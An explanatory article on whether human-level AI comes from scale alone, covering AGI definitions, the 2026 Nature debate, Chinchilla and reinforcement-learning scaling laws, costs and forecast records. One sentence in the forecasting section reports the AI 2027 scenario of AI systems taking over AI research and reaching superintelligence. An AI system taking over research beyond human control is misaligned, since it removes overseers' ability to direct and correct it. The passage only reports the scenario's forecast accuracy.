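# Whether a human-level artificial mind is only a matter of scale, and what the singularity debate assumes

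## What the claim says, and what would count as a human-level mind

A human-level artificial mind would be a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities, from arithmetic and conversation to planning, learning a trade and judging character. Computers already do many of these things, some of them better than anyone alive. Researchers disagree about whether anything important is still missing and, if so, how to get it. One camp holds the *scale claim*, that present methods are enough if they are made larger and improved in detail. Their opponents think that understanding and personality come out of long experience in a physical and social world, and that more text and more chips can't replace it. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for earlier expectations to hold. The idea usually builds on the scale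 claim and adds other assumptions.

The best-known slogan for the scale claim dates from 14 May 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just presented Gato, a single system that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A columnist at The Next Web wrote that Gato was nowhere near general intelligence, and Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, answered on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same thread, he wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, faster and more efficient to run, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He said that solving these problems, rather than philosophy about symbols, would deliver AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, flexible ability at about the human level).

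Chiang (2010), in the science fiction novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, had imagined something close to the opposite. A company called Blue Gamma sells "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and start out knowing practically nothing. They need a few months of their own time to learn to see, move their limbs and grasp how solid objects behave. Blue Gamma shortens this to about a week by running them at high speed in a "hothouse". But they need people to learn language and social life, and people live at ordinary speed, so the company hires Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, to raise them in real time, which goes on for years. Copies of one digient develop differently in different surroundings. Shortly before the launch, one digient repeats a trainer's swear word, and the company resets them all to a saved state from three days earlier, erasing everything they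 experienced since, including their first time rolling down a hill.

Chiang identifies an ingredient that is not on de Freitas's list, time spent with others, although a novella is not evidence about machines.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long wanted AI to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, replied to de Freitas almost at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the hypothesis "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but granted that the name was a little unfair because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. His evidence was a series of strange errors. DALL-E 2, an image generator, could depict an astronaut riding a horse but had trouble with a red cube on top of a blue cube. Marcus argued that failures of this kind had not changed since critics described them in 1988, and that success on a few problems does not guarantee success on others. The last point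 is sound, but a failure in 2022 does not guarantee that later systems will fail either. Marcus also proposed that builders learn from how people reason and acquire concepts, which could be good advice even if scale also works.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the argument now concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. One well-known model from 2020 had 175 billion of them, according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). The network takes in and produces text as *tokens*, chunks of a few characters, often a word or part of one.

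Training begins with prediction. Developers feed the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Then they compare this with the token that really did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Take "the cub rolled down the", followed in the original by "hill". If the network gave "hill" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. An automatic procedure nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity it pushes down is the average

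$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The formula has no term for truth or for helpfulness.

This stage trains a network to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reward. In reward training, the model makes several attempts at a task. People, other models or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a sum is right) score the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The statement "it only predicts the next word" therefore describes just the first stage of training.

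When people use the model, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the result. It can write out long working before it answers, which takes more computation and often gives a better answer. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the price of one leading model as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Whatever a user tells the model is held in the text of the conversation and is lost afterwards unless other software saves it and feeds it back in. In this respect a language model clearly differs from Chiang's digients, whose upbringing continues every day they are used.

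*Training computation* is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into all this. As a rule of thumb, prediction training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model of 175 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs roughly $10^{24}$ operations. When people in this debate talk of scale they mean parameters, tokens and computation, and also the computation spent at run time. (Fitted formulas known as scaling laws relate a model's error to the first three.)

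### Three versions of the claim

People who say that the technology for a human-level mind exists can mean quite different things by it.

- **It is already here.** Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares today's models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already general-purpose, and everything since has been improvement.
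- **The method is here and needs scale.** This is de Freitas's version. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, took it up on a podcast, where, as The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports, Brockman called the question of whether such models can get to AGI definitively answered.
- **The parts are here and need time and assembly.** On this view memory, perception, reasoning and the rest exist in some form, and the remaining work is to finish the weak ones and join them up.

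A different finding would count against each of these. For the first, it would be an ability that ordinary people have and the best models lack. The second fails if returns to scale run out early, and the third fails if one of the parts needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

The middle version leaves unclear how new an improvement can be and still count as a detail. Later in 2022, Marcus described the hypothesis as AGI from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". But de Freitas's own list included new research on memory, and the thread named a particular new design for it. If any improvement can count as a detail, however new it is, the scale claim can't fail and doesn't predict anything.

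In September 2026 Brockman more or less moved from the second version to the first. OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model from its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports him telling journalists that people looking back might well date the arrival of AGI to this model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026), citing the Washington Post, includes a blunter statement, "I think we're there", and an invitation to readers to decide for themselves. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, declared the same weekend that AGI had arrived, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as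 Information Age reports. These are personal opinions from people with money at stake, and their companies have not settled on a precise definition of AGI.

### Human-level at what?

OpenAI has used at least two definitions. One, in its charter, is autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another is systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a researcher on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the first puts economic productivity ahead of other kinds of value, such as care and ethical judgement. She also asked which humans the second refers to, and what the systems would be smarter at.

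Researchers have tried to define human-level AI more exactly. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale that compares AI with people skilled at the task in question, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that beats the median skilled person is "competent" AGI, and one that beats 90% of them is "expert". The 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still placed current models one step below "competent". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask instead whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and weight each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage the most serious gap. The equal weights call for some caution, because a system with nine perfect abilities and no lasting memory would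 score 90% but could not remember the previous day's work, which would make it useless as a colleague.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the whole approach because people differ too much in schooling, culture and tools for "human" to be a fixed point of comparison. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI tends to combine superhuman and subhuman ability in one system, so no single scale fits it. Both points are stronger objections to an exact threshold than to the kind of rough comparison people use to judge one another every day.

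All of these definitions concern performance. But "human-level mind" often also means that the system understands what it is doing, and that it is someone, with a character of its own. An example adapted from *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) shows how performance can be judged separately from these. Suppose a woman whose brother has died writes to a language model. If readers who don't know the source rate its reply above a good friend's, the model has reached human-level performance, at least on this task.

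The rating doesn't settle whether the model understands grief. One side will point out that the reply fitted her particular loss, which is how we'd judge whether a friend understood. The other side will answer that the network has only processed death as a word among other words. The rating also doesn't show whether she had the company of someone who would care about the same things tomorrow and remember the brother's name. Salvaggio thinks she did not, since the machine provides language but "cannot provide presence". More readers and better ratings would not help settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept the ratings.

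### The argument that it has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case that human-level AI already exists. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist wrote the paper, which *Nature* published in February 2026.

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases fix what "sufficient" means. People have it; a pocket calculator doesn't.
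2. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual person has, and it doesn't require working the way a brain works.
3. We credit other people with it because of how they behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Fairness demands the same standard for machines.
4. Current language models meet that standard.

For the last step they sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The middle tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any person reaches either. The authors argue that leading models had met the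 lower two.

Many critics objected to the step from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, revived an old counterexample, a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any test by keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. This shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence, and it can be good evidence without being a definition. With 50,000 possible tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different messages of a hundred tokens, so no physical system can hold the table, and a language model must compute its answers somehow. Maudlin replies that language models just show that an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

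Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to the comparison because nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains the models' output, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. I find this the weakest of the replies.

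Knowing how developers train a network is different from knowing what the trained network does. Bergen, one of the four authors, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Describing them as token predictors also leaves out their training by reward. Vannacci's test for machine intelligence requires behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for, so, oddly, people would fail it if neuroscience ever explained the brain completely.

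*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the long version of another reply in *Nature*. It cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to give confident verdicts. The paper takes this as proof that similar outputs can hide different processes. The experiment also shows a difference in performance, which is more awkward for Chen and colleagues because performance is their own standard. The paper's other objections, that models are brittle when faced with novelty and struggle with long tasks, describe the systems of early 2026 and quickly became dated. By September Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales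 describes as measuring fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. Even so, the foundation behind the test said publicly that it was not calling Astra AGI.

Chen and colleagues answer that the objection that intelligence needs a body reflects "an anthropocentric bias". People would consider an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, they argue, and Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that the definition shifts here. Chen and colleagues began with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those involve moving about in the physical world. Will Conner, in the same discussion, thought they had missed the point of the objection, which concerns learning from an environment that responds to the learner,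 whatever shape the learner has.

Hawking is a poor example because he had an ordinary childhood and could still walk when he reached adulthood. His case shows that a mind can carry on with very little movement, but it doesn't show whether one could form that way. Chen and colleagues could answer with a point from their discussion of how much data models need. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no better than one who took a single year. If that holds for minds in general, then Ana's years with the digients are necessary only for one way of making such minds.

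## Scale: what is made larger and what that buys

Whatever a language model can do has to come from computation and data. In 2022, when de Freitas declared the game over, developers were mostly scaling up the training on text, but they now scale up three things.

*Pretraining* is the prediction stage, and it grows when developers add parameters, text and other data such as code and images. *Reward training* grows when the model makes more attempts at more tasks before release. *Test-time computation* is the computation a model uses to produce a single answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, lists ways to increase it, such as drawing several answers, deliberating for longer, searching through partial solutions and checking the results. A developer pays for training once and every later answer benefits, whereas test-time computation is a new expense for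 each question.

### What a hundred times the computation buys

Pretraining has the best-studied scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a single formula to the loss each one ended with. (The loss is the average penalty per token that training pushes down.)

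$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the next word after "the cub rolled down the" could be "slope" or another word. The other two terms are the *reducible error*. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited training text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fitted values were $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$.

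Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test the formula, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalty for limited size is about 0.085 and its penalty for limited text about 0.142, so the reducible error is 0.227 and the loss about 1.92. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger raises the training computation, which is roughly $6ND$, a hundredfold, from about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations to $6 \times 10^{25}$. The two penalties fall to 0.039 and 0.074, for a total of 0.113, half of what it was. The probability that the model gives the right token, averaged as a geometric mean, rises from about 14.6% to 16.4%. The most that any predictor could reach is 18.4%.

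Adding parameters alone would lower the loss much less. With the training text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network could not get the loss below 1.84.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula and got a curve that matched the points better. One of the original team's lead authors later confirmed that the error arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original margins of error were also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that small would have required some 600,000 training runs. The refit changes the worked example only a little.

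| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Share of reducible error left | 50% | 44% |

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data a second time and also found that the published margin was more than forty times too narrow. It confirmed the main practical finding, that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Neither check shows that the formula holds far outside the range it was fitted to. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and the example above goes to 700 billion.

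The practical finding passed one real test. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and about a fifth of the text, for the same computation, and Chinchilla beat it on nearly every task. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers have since gone well past that, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the smallest Llama 3 model at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding, because their ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users would rather overtrain a small model because it is cheaper to run.

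### Why the loss does not say which abilities appear

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with intelligence. Suppose that one token in ten thousand can only be predicted by working through a chain of reasoning. A model that learns to do this and raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90% cuts its penalty on each of them by 4.5. Averaged over the whole text, the loss falls by only 0.00045, about a 250th of the improvement from the hundredfold increase above. Slightly better guesses about commas could lower the loss by the same amount, and someone who saw only the loss could not tell which change had occurred.

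Chinchilla had a clearly lower loss than Gopher but did worse on some tests of mathematics and logic, which are among the abilities people have in mind when they ask whether a machine can think. On a set of exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of them, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. In another collection of 62 tasks, it did worse than Gopher on four, including mathematical induction and logical arguments.

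*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical GPT-3-era essay, accepted that the loss would keep falling but predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any new way. They would get better at writing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. The starting point was reasonable, but the forecast proved wrong. The models that refuted it had been through a good deal of reward training as well as pretraining.

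### Training by reward has its own curves

Reward training started small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of it, only 3.75% of its pretraining computation, and that OpenAI increased the amount more than tenfold between two successive models. Such increases are easy while reward training is a small share of the total. A 27-fold increase from R1-Zero's level would make reward training use as much computation as pretraining, and each tenfold increase after that would make the total several times larger.

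Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out what such increases buy. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the share of unseen problems solved, $R$, as the computation $C$ grew. The results followed an S-curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{half}}/C)^{s}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{half}}$ the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and $s$ the steepness. The curve can be useful for planning, since a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run correctly predicted the score at 100,000.

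This formula has a ceiling that depends on how the training is done, whereas the loss formula has a floor set by language itself. Most of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tried only got the model to the same ceiling sooner, but a few moved the ceiling. Storing the numbers in the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, and using a larger model raised it again. A developer who hits a ceiling therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether the method has reached its limit or the arithmetic is too imprecise.

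Others report a straight line, with each tenfold increase in computation adding the same number of points. Meta described the training scores of its model Muse Spark this way in April 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, explain why both descriptions fit: the middle of an S-curve looks straight, so one can't rule out a ceiling until a run gets near it. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, but the run that added programming problems flattened and scored lower than the line predicted. Predictions were accurate for mathematics and poor for coding and planning.

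For agents that learn in video games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found laws that stayed accurate over a hundredfold increase in computation, at least when it measured skill by a chess-style rating rather than raw score. Those agents started without language, so the result concerns learning by reward in general.

It is harder to tell whether reward training gives a model new abilities or just makes it use its old ones more reliably. One test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem within a thousand attempts, it already had the ability. Cheng and colleagues found that reward training on mathematics mostly raised the success rate on a single attempt and lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. But on a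 planning task that the original model almost always failed, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 against 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the original could never have found it.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had better control over what their models already knew because they trained them only on chess. The networks, of up to a billion parameters, learned first from human games and then by reward on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced wrong ones. A model's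 pretraining loss predicted how well it did after reward training. As the total budget grew, the best share to spend on reward training rose from 5% to 32% for a network of 20 million parameters. In a smaller test with a language model trained on mathematics, longer pretraining also made reward training more effective. Because the two kinds of training complement each other, a developer who enlarges only one of them wastes money.

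### Paying for longer answers

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks reward training is much less efficient than it looks. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he found that 10,000 times more reward training produced the same gain as 100 times more test-time computation in benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. In his view, reward training helps largely by teaching models to make good use of long answers, and someone has to pay for the extra computation each time a model produces one.

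Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on reward training and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both points seem right, and they weaken the case for Ord's exact ratio and for his worry about lasting costs, but they don't show that reward training scales well.

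The combination has certainly worked so far. Epoch AI keeps an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. But in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord argues that reward training works only for abilities with checkable results that the industry cares enough about to train. Benchmarks mostly test such abilities, so they have become a poorer guide to other abilities. This matters because a human-level mind would also need abilities such as judging character, where results can't be checked automatically the way a proof or a program can.

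### Two arguments that scale is enough

The best-known argument from history is in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward, observes that over 70 years of AI research the most effective methods were general ones that make use of computation, "and by a large margin". In chess and Go, for example, programs that relied on massive search and learning beat programs full of expert knowledge. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers plan as though the amount available to them were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the subject. This helps for a while, until much more computation becomes available and general methods overtake theirs. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover ideas of space, objects or other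 agents, not the ideas themselves.

Someone can accept the whole of *The Bitter Lesson* and still reject the scale claim, because the essay supports a kind of method without showing that today's method is the right one. A language model learns from text that people wrote, which could be seen as an indirect way of building in human knowledge. Sutton seems to lean toward this view. In 2025 he and David Silver argued for an "era of experience", in which systems learn from the results of their own actions.

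Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, defends the scale claim itself in *The scaling hypothesis*. The argument runs roughly like this.

1. Neural networks show "blessings of scale". As models, data and the variety of tasks grow, they become more stable, generalise better and need fewer examples to learn something new.
2. This happens because small networks with little data can get by on superficial patterns and memorised fragments, while problems that are hard and varied enough force a network to learn what really produces the data.
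3. Predicting text is such a problem. Grammar and common facts bring the early gains, and what remains after that is the part that depends on reasoning and on knowledge of the world.
4. So intelligence is "just" simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a very large scale, and enough scale will produce it.

Premise 1 is the best supported. Premise 2 is plausible for many abilities, but Chinchilla's results in logic are slight evidence against treating it as a rule, since the model did worse there despite more text and a lower loss. The argument depends most on premise 3. Even if the last part of the reducible error does depend on reasoning, training will reduce the easiest errors first, and there may be a great many obscure names and dates to learn before it gets to the reasoning. The argument includes no estimate of how long that would take or what it would cost.

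In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord objects to how much computation scaling requires. Scaling laws look like steady progress on the axes papers usually use, where each step is a tenfold increase, but like sharply diminishing returns on ordinary axes. On Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each halving of the reducible error takes about a hundred times the computation, so three halvings take about a million times. Ord works from OpenAI's 2020 curves, on which a single halving of the loss takes about a million times the computation. That figure is higher partly because those curves do not subtract the loss that no model can eliminate, which comes from the unpredictability of language. Ord compares scaling to an algorithm that takes exponential time, where nobody would call reducing the constant factor great progress.

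The comparison is a little too harsh. Under a power law, the compute required grows as a fixed power of accuracy (between the sixth and the seventh in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula), which is very steep but not exponential. A small fall in loss may also be worth a lot, as the example of the token in ten thousand showed. Ord's main point still holds, though. The scaling law predicts improvement for as long as the inputs keep multiplying, so anyone who predicts steady progress is also predicting that inputs will grow exponentially or become exponentially cheaper.

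### Do better algorithms count as scale?

Inputs have become cheaper faster than Sutton's argument requires. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later another could do so for 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to under fivefold a year two years later. Some of the early drop may reflect companies losing the premium they could charge before they had competitors, and some may reflect discounts funded by investors.

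The price of computation also falls, but according to Roodman and Bye only about a sixth as fast. If this compares growth rates, the price falls around 1.5-fold a year. Most of the 13-fold fall must therefore come from pricing and better ways of building, training and running models.

Whether this supports the scale claim depends on how new the improvements were. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the ratio of training text to parameters. By their formula, a model with Gopher's ratio would have needed about two times (with refitted constants) or three times (with the original ones) as much computation as Chinchilla to match its loss. Khatri and colleagues' improvement in numerical precision was a detail. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to a new idea, the transformer,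 which replaced older recurrent networks and is the design behind today's language models. Its advantage also grew with the amount of computation, so a comparison on small machines would have missed most of it.

The strict version of the scale claim is false as an account of how the field got here. More computation on the networks of 2012 would not have been enough, or at least not at a price anyone could have paid. The real disagreement is over whether another advance as large as the transformer is still needed, and the falling price of matching old scores can't settle it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, while the price of running the best models rises by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. A human-level mind, if one doesn't exist yet, will first appear among the models that are most expensive to run.

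### What could run out

Text was the first limit people noticed. Hoffmann and colleagues extended their ratio to project that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, so one such model would need most of it. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the formula to count tokens of distinct text separately from the total used in training. The two numbers were the same in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Earlier experiments suggest that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades. Reward training needs little new text because the models produce their own attempts, but it needs tasks and reliable ways to score the attempts.

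Chips are currently scarcer than text. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, even though Broadcom had doubled the computing power of the Google-designed chips it ships in a single quarter. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase needed for one halving in the worked example takes almost five years if the largest training runs keep the same share of the total. Useful capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips also improved.

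Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* identifies computation as the key to AI progress and extrapolates its growth to the end of the decade. It projects that AI would then require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and gigawatts of electricity, where one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The report concludes that developers could find the power if they thought the returns justified the expense.

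Spending has grown faster than computing capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is rising about fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would raise its annual rate from $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion. Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. The year is a guess, but spending can't keep quadrupling for long, and once it stops quadrupling, further progress will depend much more on cheaper computation and better ideas.

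## How the claim about scale has fared against events

Companies that spend billions on computation are betting on the scale claim. Since 2022, people on both sides have made public predictions, and some can now be checked against events.

### What each side expected

Marcus made the most specific prediction. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029. In 2022, soon after replying to de Freitas, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to watch a film and explain what was happening, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed at least three.

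The broadest sceptical forecast comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its survey had 475 respondents, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to van der Weij, 67% worked at universities and 19% at companies. Most were therefore outside the firms that train the largest models, so they probably knew less about what was coming, but they also had a smaller financial stake in the answer. As The Decoder reports, 60% also expected that at least half of the methods behind human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic instead of learned numbers. The question about scaling had no deadline, so the forecast is hard to score.

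De Freitas gave no date either, but other optimists did, and many of their dates have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, five of which were settled by September. Only one of the five came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

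### Most forecasters expected too little

The largest scoring exercise, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), points the other way. It compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger, but Todd treats it as a small error, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to.

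| What was forecast | Who forecast it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
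| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the other forecasters, but his FrontierMath forecast was still more than three years too late, with a score of 97% expected only in 2030. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about a year. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

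All of the forecasts in the table are about how fast AI would progress. Someone could have been wrong about every one of them and still be right that scaling will stop short of a human-level mind.

### Exams, long tasks and theorems

In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of expert knowledge across many disciplines. The best model at the time answered 8% of them correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

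An exam question takes minutes, and most work takes longer, so METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time that skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

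$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for ten hours.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of checkable tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor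 of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

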